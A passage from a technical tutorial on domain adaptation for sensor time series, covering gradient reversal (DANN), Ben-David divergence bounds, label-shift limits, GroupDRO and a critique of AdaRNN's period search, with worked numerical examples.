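Standard software for training networks minimises a single loss, but here the discriminator must reduce its loss while the feature extractor increases it. Ganin and colleagues achieve both by inserting a gradient reversal layer between the two. The layer passes features forward unchanged, and during backpropagation it multiplies the gradient of the discriminator's loss by −1 before it reaches the feature extractor.

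Take an invented network with a single feature, $z=wx$, and a window from domain 1 with $x=2$. The weight $w$ is 0.5, so $z=1$. The gesture classifier gives the correct gesture a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})=0.731$, and the discriminator gives the correct domain $1/(1+e^{-2z})=0.881$. The gradients of the two losses with respect to $z$ are

$$\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial z}=0.731-1=-0.269,\qquad \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial z}=2\,(0.881-1)=-0.238.$$

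Both are negative, so a larger $z$ would improve both predictions. The reversal layer turns −0.238 into +0.238. To get the gradient for $w$, one adds the two contributions and multiplies by $x=2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the outcome depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | From gesture loss | From domain loss, reversed | Sum | New $w$ | New $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.269 | 0 | −0.269 | 0.554 | 1.108 |
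| 1 | −0.269 | +0.238 | −0.031 | 0.506 | 1.012 |
| 2 | −0.269 | +0.477 | +0.208 | 0.458 | 0.917 |

Without the penalty, $z$ rises. With $\alpha=1$ it hardly moves, and with $\alpha=2$ it falls, although that makes the gesture prediction worse. For a window from domain 2, the reversed gradient has the opposite sign and raises $z$, so over many steps the domains' features move towards each other. The discriminator's own weight goes from 2 to 2.012 (for $\alpha=1$), which makes it slightly better at recognising the domain. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the original version, in which the reversal layer multiplies by $-\alpha$ instead of −1, so $\alpha$ affects only the feature extractor and not how fast the discriminator learns.

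With more than two training domains, the discriminator can predict which of them a window belongs to. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, use one discriminator per domain, each separating its domain from all the rest. They found that convergence with gradient reversal depended heavily on the settings, and they replaced it with alternating updates and a random projection in front of each discriminator. (DIVERSIFY keeps the reversal layer, but Lu and colleagues feed it pseudo domain labels instead of known ones.)

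### From the discriminator to an error bound

DANN has a theoretical motive that goes back to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that a learner can choose from, each answering 0 or 1. The $\mathcal H$-divergence between two distributions is

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_P[h(x)=1]-\Pr_Q[h(x)=1]\big|.$$

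The divergence ranges from 0 to 2, and training a discriminator gives an estimate of it. Suppose the sample has equally many windows from each domain, and $\mathcal H$ contains, for each of its classifiers, the same classifier with its outputs flipped. If the best classifier in $\mathcal H$ assigns a share $e$ of the windows to the wrong domain, the sample divergence is $2(1-2e)$. This equals 0 when that classifier does no better than chance ($e = 1/2$) and 2 when it makes no errors.

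To bound errors, Ben-David and colleagues use a related set, $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$. Each of its members takes two classifiers from $\mathcal H$ and answers 1 exactly where they disagree. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is therefore twice the largest possible change, from one domain to the other, in how often two classifiers disagree. For any classifier $h$ in $\mathcal H$, with error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the target,

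$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier, $h^*$. The proof starts on the target, where $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\Pr_T[h\ne h^*]$. The disagreement rates on the target and the source differ by at most half the divergence. On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

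To illustrate the terms, suppose each classifier reads one sensor and outputs "extension" when the amplitude exceeds a threshold and "flexion" otherwise. Two such classifiers disagree when the amplitude lies between their thresholds, so $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$ consists of intervals. In the source domain, amplitudes are uniform between 0 and 4 and the correct threshold is 2. The learned classifier uses that threshold, so it makes no source errors.

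| Target | Amplitudes | Correct rule for extension | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger contractions | 1 to 5 | Above 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Signal half as strong | 0 to 2 | Above 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| Bracelet rotated | 0 to 4 | Below 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the interval from 0 to 2 contains half the source windows and all the target windows, which gives the 0.50. The best joint threshold is 1, which misclassifies a quarter of the source windows and none of the target windows. Using the ratio between two sensors that weaken equally would remove both terms. In the third row, the inputs are already alike, so there is nothing to match. All the error is in $\lambda$, which nobody can compute without target labels.

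The full theorem adds a term because the divergence is estimated from a finite sample. For $m'$ unlabelled windows per domain and a confidence of $1-\delta$, the term is $4\sqrt{(2v\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta))/m'}$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. For thresholds, $v=1$, so with 10,000 windows per domain and 95% confidence the term is 0.19. This assumes independent samples, and overlapping windows are not independent. Neural networks have far larger VC dimensions, so the bound is a poor guide to a trained network's actual error, though it is useful for identifying the quantities that matter.

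Even as a guide for DANN, the bound is incomplete. Ganin and colleagues note that the guarantee carries over to the features only if the discriminator is at least as flexible as the gesture classifier. The bound then applies to the features after training, so $\lambda$ has to be recomputed for them. Training changes $\lambda$, and nothing in the objective keeps it small.

### When the target is unseen

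With several training domains $P_1,\dots,P_k$ and no target data, the divergence between source and target is unknown. Albuquerque and colleagues fill the gap with the set $\mathcal M$ of all mixtures of the training domains. They prove that no two mixtures can be further apart than the two most different training domains. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, restate the resulting bound. For any weights $a_i\ge0$ that add up to 1,

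$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\sum_i a_i\big(\varepsilon_i(h)+\lambda_i\big)+\tfrac12\min_{S\in\mathcal M}d(S,P_T)+\tfrac12\max_{i,j}d(P_i,P_j),$$

where $d$ stands for $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, $\varepsilon_i(h)$ is the error on training domain $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the joint error for that domain and the target. To derive it, one writes down the two-domain bound for each training domain and averages. The distance from the target to each training domain is then at most the distance from the target to the nearest mixture plus the distance from there to the training domain.

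Going through the nearest mixture of training domains can make the bound much looser. Sicilia and colleagues give an example with two training domains, one uniform between 0 and 2 and the other between 2 and 4. The target is uniform between 1 and 3, and one threshold is correct everywhere, so its actual error is zero. If the target were known, averaging the two-domain bounds would limit the threshold's target error to 50%. With the target unknown, the bound is the sum of 50% for the distance from the target to the nearest mixture and 100% for the gap between the training domains. The total of 150% rules nothing out, since an error rate can't exceed 100%. Sicilia and colleagues show that the set $\mathcal M$ can include more than the mixtures, provided its members are on average no further from the training domains than those domains are from each other. In this example the target itself qualifies,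 which lowers the bound to 100%.

The formal argument for matching the training domains is that it reduces the last term of the bound. This argument fails in the simplest case, sub-population shift, where the target is exactly a mixture of the training domains and the same labelling rule holds everywhere. The target error is then a weighted average of the training errors, however different the training domains are. Albuquerque and colleagues' corollary for this case still adds the largest divergence between training domains, so matching lowers the bound even though the error does not depend on that divergence.

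Matching can therefore help only with targets that are not mixtures of the training domains, and for those the distance to the nearest mixture matters. Sicilia and colleagues show that training may increase this distance. Diverse training domains make it more likely that some mixture lies near a new wearer, but DANN makes the domains' features more alike. This shrinks the set of mixtures and may leave the target farther from the nearest one. Sicilia and colleagues therefore add a training step that keeps the domains diverse while DANN aligns them.

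Albuquerque and colleagues tested whether the distance grows in practice by training on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, leaving out one of the four each time. In most cases, matching the other three also brought the unseen one closer to them. They also classified the emotional state of 15 people from electrical brain activity, where the labelling rule probably varies between people. Matching raised accuracy on an unseen person to 55.8%, from 52.0% with ERM, so it can help a little even where the theory's assumptions are doubtful.

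A plausible explanation is that wearers often differ in the same few ways. If the training wearers have fat layers of different thickness, matching favours features that don't depend on thickness, and these will also work for a new wearer with a thicker layer than any in the training data. But if all the training wearers wore the bracelet the same way round, matching does nothing to make the features independent of its rotation.

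The target's features must therefore lie near some mixture of the training features, and one classifier must work on both. Training data cannot confirm either assumption, but some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what must be assumed about the two distributions for adaptation to work, even when unlabelled target data are available. Sicilia and colleagues simply assume that the joint error stays small after training.

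### Unequal class proportions

The main objection to distribution matching applies when class proportions differ between domains. For example, one wearer's 100 windows might include 50 extensions and another's only 10. If the features have exactly the same distribution for both wearers, any classifier based on them must predict "extension" equally often for both, so it must misclassify some windows.

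| Windows called "extension", per wearer | Fewest errors, first wearer | Fewest errors, second wearer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points, the difference between 50% and 10%. This holds even if a classifier on the original signals could label every window correctly, in which case perfect matching would cause all 40 points of error.

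Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general version that also covers features that match only partly. Let $D_Y$ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure between 0 and 1) between the class proportions of the two domains, and $D_Z$ the same measure between their features. Whenever $D_Y\ge D_Z$,

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{D_Y}-\sqrt{D_Z}\big)^2.$$

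For the two wearers, $D_Y=0.147$. With perfectly matched features, the theorem implies a total error of at least 7%. Direct counting gives 40%, so the actual error can be several times the theorem's lower bound.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three datasets of digit images whose class proportions differ. In all four transfers they tried, accuracy on the target rose sharply within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept rising. This pattern would be expected if further matching forces errors. The decline could have other causes, since the datasets differ in much besides class proportions, but they saw similar curves on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced.

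For time series the objection is serious, because successive stretches of a recording may contain different classes. The wind-tunnel recordings are an extreme case. If two blocks each contain a single, different gas, perfectly matching their feature distributions would remove the information needed to tell the gases apart. The labels of both blocks are known during training, so the classification loss counteracts this effect, and the network learns a compromise that depends on $\alpha$.

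Matching can also fail when the two domains have equal label proportions. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct in both domains. But if the feature extractor adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones, both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. However, label 1 now occupies the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any prediction that is right for a feature value in one domain is wrong for it in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%.

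The Ben-David bound explains what happened. Before the transformation, half the divergence was 1 and $\lambda$ was 0. Afterwards, the divergence is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1. The bound for a classifier with no source errors is therefore 100% in both cases. Matching has only replaced a large divergence, which we can measure, with a large $\lambda$, which we can't measure without target labels.

### Matching class by class

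The usual response is to match $P(z\mid y)$ instead of $P(z)$. The penalty then compares one wearer's extensions only with other wearers' extensions, and flexions with flexions. Albuquerque and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, CIDDG, which uses a separate domain discriminator for each class.

Different class proportions then no longer make errors unavoidable, although they can still change the total error rate. If the features of each gesture have the same distribution for both wearers, the classifier's error rate on each gesture is also the same for both. Suppose it gets 5% of extensions and 20% of flexions wrong. The wearer with equal numbers of both gestures has an error rate of 12.5%, and the wearer with 10% extensions has $0.1\times5+0.9\times20=18.5\%$. The example with flipped halves is also no longer a solution, because label 1 would have to occupy the same half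 in both domains.

A related remedy keeps the ordinary penalty but reweights the windows. Giving the second wearer's extensions a weight of 5 and the flexions a weight of 5/9 gives each gesture half of the total weight. Sicilia and colleagues recommend a version of DANN with importance weights like these when a large label shift is known to exist. In domain adaptation, both remedies must be applied without target labels. OOD generalisation is easier in this respect, because every window in the penalty comes from the training data and has a label.

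Class-by-class matching needs each class to occur in at least two domains, and the wind tunnel's single-gas blocks do not meet this requirement. It also splits the data into small groups. With seven gestures, a batch of 64 windows from one wearer contains about nine windows per gesture, but the covariance matrix of just eight features has 36 distinct entries to estimate. Matching also gives no guarantee for a new wearer, whose extensions may look unlike anyone else's.

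In the synthetic signals of Spurious-Fourier, class-by-class matching can detect the spurious low frequency, which ordinary matching misses. Within one class, the distribution of the low frequency differs between the two training domains (80% against 90% agreement with the label) and that of the high frequency does not, so the penalty falls only on the low frequency. But the difference is so small that a discriminator given the class and the low frequency would identify the domain correctly in only 55% of cases, and the penalty has to outweigh the 10 points of training accuracy gained by using the low frequency instead of the high one. If the low frequency had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training domains, class-by-class matching would not have penalised it at any value of $\alpha$.

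## Searching for the hardest split of a series

Distribution matching requires every window to be assigned to a domain. When the domains are unlabelled, AdaRNN and DIVERSIFY use the split whose parts differ most, called the "worst case" in both papers. Elsewhere in machine learning, "worst case" and "adversarial" usually refer to a search for inputs or distributions on which a model has a high loss. A model trained against one of these worst cases may not be prepared for the others.

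### Three meanings of "worst case"

An adversarial example is a single input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a particular model misclassifies it. Training on such inputs makes a model less sensitive to small disturbances. A new person wearing the sensor is a different problem, because every window of the series changes, often by a lot.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) searches over whole distributions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, state its objective as

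$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal Q$ is the set of distributions that the test data might follow. In their version, GroupDRO, the training data come in labelled groups and $\mathcal Q$ contains every mixture of them. Since the loss on a mixture cannot exceed the loss on the worst group, the objective reduces to $\min_\theta\max_g \mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell]$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$.

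In the earlier example with two sub-domains weighted 0.9 and 0.1, ERM selects a classifier with errors of 5% and 50% over one with 10% on both, while GroupDRO selects the second. GroupDRO protects against a change in the group weights, but it gives no guarantee for a new wearer whose data are not a mixture of the training groups.

GroupDRO also needs help to work with large networks. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so there is nothing left to rebalance. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and few of the blond people were men. With standard training, ERM and GroupDRO both reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, although their average accuracy was close to 95%. When training stopped early, GroupDRO reached 88.3% on the worst group and ERM 25.0%, and GroupDRO's average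 accuracy was about 3 points lower than ERM's. (In a similar task with birds on land or water backgrounds, GroupDRO helped even without early stopping, raising the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9%.)

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, do without groups. They start from a single training distribution $P_0$ and minimise the highest loss over all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of it:

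$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

The distance $D$ is the transport cost of moving the examples of $P_0$ until they form $P$, measured in the features of the network's last hidden layer. Changing a label has infinite cost. An image's pixels may therefore change a great deal as long as its features stay close to the originals, unlike in training on imperceptible changes.

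In practice, the algorithm changes each training input by gradient ascent so as to increase

$$\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|^2,$$

where $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the original input and label, $g$ gives the features and $\gamma$ sets the price of moving away. It adds the changed inputs to the dataset with their old labels, continues training and repeats the cycle a few times.

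Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With $\gamma=1$ and four cycles, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 33.5% on photographed house numbers, from 54.8% to 58.4% on a version of MNIST with altered colours and backgrounds, and from 40.6% to 44.1% on synthetic digits. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, it fell from 78.9% to 76.8%. They attribute the drop to the similarity of USPS and MNIST, because the algorithm trains on harder distributions farther from MNIST, and this can reduce accuracy on domains close to it.

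AdaRNN and DIVERSIFY maximise something else. They divide the existing training data and look for the division with the largest distance between the parts, and neither the model's loss nor any new data enters into it. Suppose that one can split a recording by day, which gives signals of very different strength but a 10% error on both days, or by electrode position, which gives similar signals but errors of 2% and 18%. The largest distance is between days, and the highest loss is at one of the electrode positions. (Some other methods search for the partition that most violates invariance, which brings the labels back in.)

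| Method | What the search changes | What it maximises | What training then protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | One input, slightly | Loss on that input | Small disturbances |
| GroupDRO | The weights of known groups | Average loss | A test set dominated by a difficult group |
| Adversarial data augmentation | The training distribution, up to a set distance | Average loss | New inputs whose features stay near the training features |
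| AdaRNN and DIVERSIFY | The division of the training data | Distance between the parts | Further changes of the kind that separates the parts |

The protection in the last row comes entirely from the matching that follows the split.

### Temporal covariate shift

*AdaRNN* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2021) addresses forecasting as well as classification. Its backbone is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence one time step at a time, each time updating a vector called the hidden state.

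AdaRNN assumes that a training series consists of $K$ consecutive periods $\mathcal D_1,\dots,\mathcal D_K$, whose number and boundaries are not known in advance. All segments within a period follow one distribution. $P(x)$ changes between periods, and between the training periods and the future, but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The paper calls this temporal covariate shift. Its example is the stock market, where financial factors fluctuate but the economic laws that link them to prices do not change. If traders began to react differently to the same factors, that would be concept shift, and the assumption would fail.

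Du and colleagues also apply the idea to activity recognition, where they attribute the shift within the training set to different users and different activities. A change in the mix of activities is label shift, which leaves $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged only if a window determines its activity almost completely. The assumption that $P(y\mid x)$ stays fixed is therefore stronger there than it looks.

Because the periods are consecutive, the search covers few possible splits, but it cannot group two winters without including the summer between them.

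### The search for dissimilar periods

The first stage of AdaRNN, which Du and colleagues call temporal distribution characterisation, looks for the number of periods and the boundaries that maximise

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\,\sum_{j\ne i} d(\mathcal D_i,\mathcal D_j),\qquad K\le K_0,$$

with a lower and an upper limit on the length of each period. The distance $d$ can be the MMD or any other measure of difference.

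Solving this exactly for a long series takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm cuts the series into ten equal parts and allows boundaries only between parts. For two periods, it tries all nine possible boundaries and keeps the one with the largest distance between the two sides. For more periods, it adds further boundaries one at a time in the same way. The search is greedy because it never revisits an earlier boundary.

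Suppose the ten parts of a series have means 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, and the distance between two pieces is the difference of their means.

| Cut after part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cut: distance between the two sides | 1.78 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.25 | 2.40 | 2.75 | **3.43** | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Second cut: distance within the piece it divides | 0.67 | 0.80 | **1.00** | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0 |

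The first cut falls after part 7, leaving a mean of 0.57 on the left and 4 on the right. The same two-way test inside the left piece puts the next cut after part 3. The three periods then have means of 0, 1 and 4, which matches how the series was built.

The full objective has the same value, 5.33, whether the second cut falls after part 1, 2 or 3, so it gives no reason to choose part 3. When the means of the three pieces rise from left to right, the three distances between them add up to twice the gap between the lowest and highest means, and that gap is 4 for all three cuts. A distance that also depends on variation within a piece could give the three cuts different values.

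The objective has a larger problem in choosing the number of periods. Du and colleagues describe it as an average distance, but it divides the sum by $K$, while the sum has $K(K-1)$ terms. If every pair of periods were the same distance $d$ apart, the value would be $(K-1)d$. It would be nine times as large for ten periods as for two, without any period being more distinct. The ten-part series behaves similarly:

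| Periods | Boundaries after parts | Objective | True average over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 3, 7 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 3, 7, 8 | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | Every part | 16.80 | 1.87 |

The fourth period comes from a cut between two identical parts, yet the objective still rises by 40%. The search therefore needs the cap $K_0$, which Du and colleagues introduce to avoid over-splitting. Dividing the objective by the number of pairs would not solve the problem, because here it would select two periods instead of the correct three. Du and colleagues tested 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 periods. On two air-quality stations, three and five periods gave the lowest errors, and more periods made the forecasts worse.

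The greedy shortcut saves little computation at this scale, because the five values of $K$ that they tried allow only 256 ways to place boundaries between ten parts, and a computer could score them all. The coarse grid matters more, because their air-quality training set covers 29,232 hours, so each part lasts about four months and a boundary can miss the actual change by two months.

### The maximum-entropy argument

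Du and colleagues justify searching for the most dissimilar periods, rather than the most natural ones, with the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, when information is incomplete, one chooses the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known, because it adds the fewest assumptions. They argue that, without prior knowledge of the split, the periods should be as diverse as possible "to maximize the entropy of the total distributions", which leaves the model better prepared for an unknown future.

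However, splitting a series does not change its total distribution. If $X$ is a value from the series and $S$ the number of its period, then

$$H(X)=H(X\mid S)+I(X;S).$$

Here $H(X)$ is the total entropy, $H(X\mid S)$ is the average entropy within periods, and $I(X;S)$ is the information a value carries about its period. More dissimilar periods raise $I(X;S)$ and lower $H(X\mid S)$ by the same amount.

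Suppose each of the ten parts contains only its mean value. The total entropy is then 1.57 bits. After the first cut, 0.69 bits are within periods and 0.88 bits are between them. After the second cut, all 1.57 bits are between periods. The search has made each period less varied without changing the total entropy.

The training loss does change the mix, because it weights every period equally regardless of length. This lowers the entropy of the weighted data to 1.49 bits with two periods and raises it to 1.58 bits with three. The principle of maximum entropy therefore gives no general reason to prefer the most dissimilar periods, so that choice must be justified by its results or by a different argument.

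### Matching every hidden state

Once AdaRNN has its periods, it trains the network to predict well in each of them while making the hidden states similar across them. The prediction loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_j|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal D_j|}\ell\big(y_i^j,\mathcal M(x_i^j)\big),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the network and $|\mathcal D_j|$ the number of segments in period $j$. This already differs from ERM. If the sub-domains with weights 0.9 and 0.1 were two periods, the classifier with errors of 5% and 50% would score 27.5% under this loss and the one with 10% on both would score 10%. Like GroupDRO, AdaRNN would choose the second, before any matching takes place.

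The simplest penalty would match only the final hidden state, from which the network makes its prediction. Du and colleagues match the states at all $V$ time steps, because each one contains only part of the information about the sequence. For periods $i$ and $j$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{tdm}}(\mathcal D_i,\mathcal D_j)=\sum_{t=1}^{V}\alpha_{ij}^t\,d(h_i^t,h_j^t),$$

where $h_i^t$ stands for the hidden states at step $t$ in period $i$ and $\alpha_{ij}^t$ is the weight of that step. The full loss adds the average penalty over all pairs of periods, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. (This average does divide by the number of pairs.)

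The network first trains for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on the prediction loss alone, so that its hidden states mean something before the matching begins. All weights start at $1/V$. After each epoch, the algorithm compares the distance at every step with its value one epoch earlier. If the distance has fallen, the weight stays the same. Otherwise the algorithm multiplies the weight by

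$$1+\sigma\big(d^{(n)}-d^{(n-1)}\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $n$ is the epoch, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Consider a sequence with three time steps whose distances were all 0.20 in the previous epoch.

| Time step | New distance | Factor | Weight before rescaling | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.500 | 0.500 | 0.373 |
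| 3 | 0.30 | 1.525 | 0.508 | 0.379 |

Steps at which matching fails to reduce the distance gain weight, much as boosting algorithms give more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. A tiny random increase in distance raises the weight almost as much as a real one, because an unchanged distance multiplies the weight by 1.5 and a rise of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.525.

Du and colleagues also tried using a small network to output the weights and giving every step the same weight. Both did worse, and the network did worse still without the initial ten epochs.

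### What AdaRNN achieved

AdaRNN was tested on four tasks: recognising six activities from smartphone recordings of 30 people, and forecasting air quality at four stations in Beijing, a household's electricity use, and share prices. Most of the networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of RNN. MMD-RNN matches only the final output, using the MMD as its distance. In the table, errors are root-mean-square errors, and the result for share prices is the correlation between predicted and actual returns.

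| Task | Measure | Plain GRU | MMD-RNN | Best other method | AdaRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Accuracy | 85.7% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 88.4% |
| Air quality, mean of four stations | Error | 0.0448 | 0.0275 | 0.0265 | 0.0222 |
| Electricity use | Error | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| Share prices | Correlation | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.115 |

AdaRNN performed best on all four datasets. The gains are modest except in air quality, where its error is half that of the plain GRU. Du and colleagues report an average reduction of 73.57% for that comparison, which does not follow from the errors they list. The results are averages over five runs, and the tables give no measure of spread, so the smallest differences are hard to judge.

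These comparisons don't test the search for dissimilar periods, because the competing methods that needed periods used the same ones. The difference between AdaRNN and MMD-RNN reflects that AdaRNN matches all hidden states instead of only the last one. To test the search, Du and colleagues kept the matching method, used two periods, and compared AdaRNN's split with a random one and with one intended to make the periods similar. The errors for AdaRNN's split match those for the Tiantan station in the main results.

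| Split | Share of data in each period | MMD | Cosine distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.898 | 0.975 | 0.0233 |
| Intended to be similar | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.910 | 0.997 | 0.0239 |
| AdaRNN | 0.66 / 0.33 | 0.932 | 0.986 | 0.0164 |

The error is 30% lower with AdaRNN's split than with the random one, a larger effect than that of the more elaborate matching. MMD-RNN had an error of 0.0183 at this station with AdaRNN's periods, so simple matching on the chosen split did better than full matching on a random split.

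It is less clear whether dissimilarity caused the improvement. The split intended to be similar has a larger distance than the random split on all four measures that Du and colleagues report, and it is the most dissimilar of the three by cosine distance. Yet it has the highest error, slightly above that of the random split. The MMD varies by only 4% across the three splits, and the CORAL values match in their first six decimal places. Three splits that differ this little are not enough to show that error falls as distance grows. Training on all nine possible cuts would have been a better test.

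Each period has equal weight, so a segment from the shorter period counts three times as much as one from the longer period in the first two rows and twice as much in the last. None of the boundaries falls on a tenth of the series, so the search in this experiment must have used a different grid from the one that Du and colleagues describe. AdaRNN's shorter period contains about 400 days, so both of its periods include every season, and the difference between them is not simply winter against summer.

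Most of the improvement over the plain GRU does not depend on finding the right split. The GRU's error at Tiantan was 0.0475, and AdaRNN with a random split removed almost four-fifths of the gap between that and 0.0164. Matching across almost any boundary may help, but the equal weighting of periods, the extra training stage or other differences between the networks could also contribute.

Lu and colleagues later compared methods on EMG gestures by training on three groups of people and testing on a fourth, which makes the results relevant to new wearers. Average accuracy was 67.4% for ERM, 72.8% for GroupDRO and 75.8% for AdaRNN. AdaRNN used a different backbone, which they describe as stronger, so its lead cannot be credited to the split alone.

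### Does a dissimilar past prepare a model for the future?

Du and colleagues also appeal to theory. They cite Kuznetsov and Mohri (2014), *Generalization Bounds for Time Series Prediction with Non-Stationary Processes*, in support of the claim that diversity matters. The longer journal version, Kuznetsov and Mohri's *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes* (2016), defines the discrepancy $\bar d(t_1,t_2)$ between two times as the largest change in expected loss, from one time to the other, for any predictor that the learner could choose. When the dependence between distant observations fades, the expected loss at a future time $T+s$ is, with high probability, at most

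$$\text{average past loss}+\frac2T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar d(t,T+s)+\text{terms for model complexity and sample size}.$$

The bound includes only discrepancies between past times and the future one, so moving a boundary between past periods changes none of its terms. If anything, differences between past periods loosen the bound. Suppose the first half of a series has a discrepancy of 0.4 from the second half. By the triangle inequality, the discrepancies between each half and the future must add up to at least 0.4, so their average is at least 0.2 and the middle term is at least 0.4. Without such a break in the past, the middle term could be zero.

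A varied past can still be useful to a forecaster who knows which part of it is relevant. In *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (2018), Kuznetsov and Mohri give each past observation its own weight. One of their examples is a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend on its current state. Equal weights generally leave a discrepancy between past and future, which disappears when all the weight is on the past steps that started from today's state. The more varied the past, the more likely it is to contain such steps. But this argument supports finding the periods that most resemble the present, whereas AdaRNN weights all periods equally. It also relies on recent observations of the series to be forecast, and OOD classification has none from the new wearer.

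The matching penalty provides a better argument for AdaRNN's search. If two periods already have the same distribution, the penalty is close to zero and has little effect on training. Splitting the series between dissimilar periods gives the penalty a difference to reduce. This helps only if the series continues to change in the same way.

Matching can be harmful even when a change continues, because the feature that changed may be needed for the forecast. Suppose the average pollution to be forecast is 1 in one period and 4 in another. If the final hidden states have exactly the same distribution in both periods, so do the forecasts, and the errors in their average add up to at least 3 across the two periods. This is the forecasting counterpart of the problem with unequal class proportions, and it can occur even when temporal covariate shift holds exactly. A search for the largest distance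 tends to select the periods where this conflict is strongest. AdaRNN avoids the extreme case because the prediction loss counteracts the penalty. The air-quality results suggest that this compromise can work well, but $\lambda$ has to be tuned for each task, and Du and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 0.5.

AdaRNN searches for periods only once, before it trains the network. It chooses the split whose periods differ most in the original data, but matching changes the features, and a different boundary may then separate them better. For example, matching could remove a large change in level near the end of a series but leave a small change in frequency halfway through. Du and colleagues kept the two stages separate to limit computation and left joint optimisation to future work.

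## How DIVERSIFY finds latent sub-domains and removes them from the features

Lu and colleagues divide DIVERSIFY into four steps. Step 1 cuts the recordings into windows and happens only once. Steps 2 to 4 form a round, which repeats many times during training. Each round searches for sub-domains again, so the split can change along with the features. The sub-domains need not be continuous stretches of time, and the method works with various backbones.

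### Which layers each step trains

The algorithm gives each window one sub-domain number, so it cannot split a window between sub-domains. Lu and colleagues first rescale all the EMG windows with the same minimum and maximum. This preserves differences in signal strength between wearers, which the search can detect.

The network begins with a feature extractor $f$, made of two convolutional blocks. A "bottleneck" $b$ and a classifier $c$ follow, each a single fully connected layer. Steps 2, 3 and 4 share the feature extractor, but each has its own bottleneck and classifier. Steps 3 and 4 also have a discriminator $a$ behind a gradient reversal layer.

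| Step | Label to predict | Label the features should not reveal | Layers that change |
|---|---|---|---|
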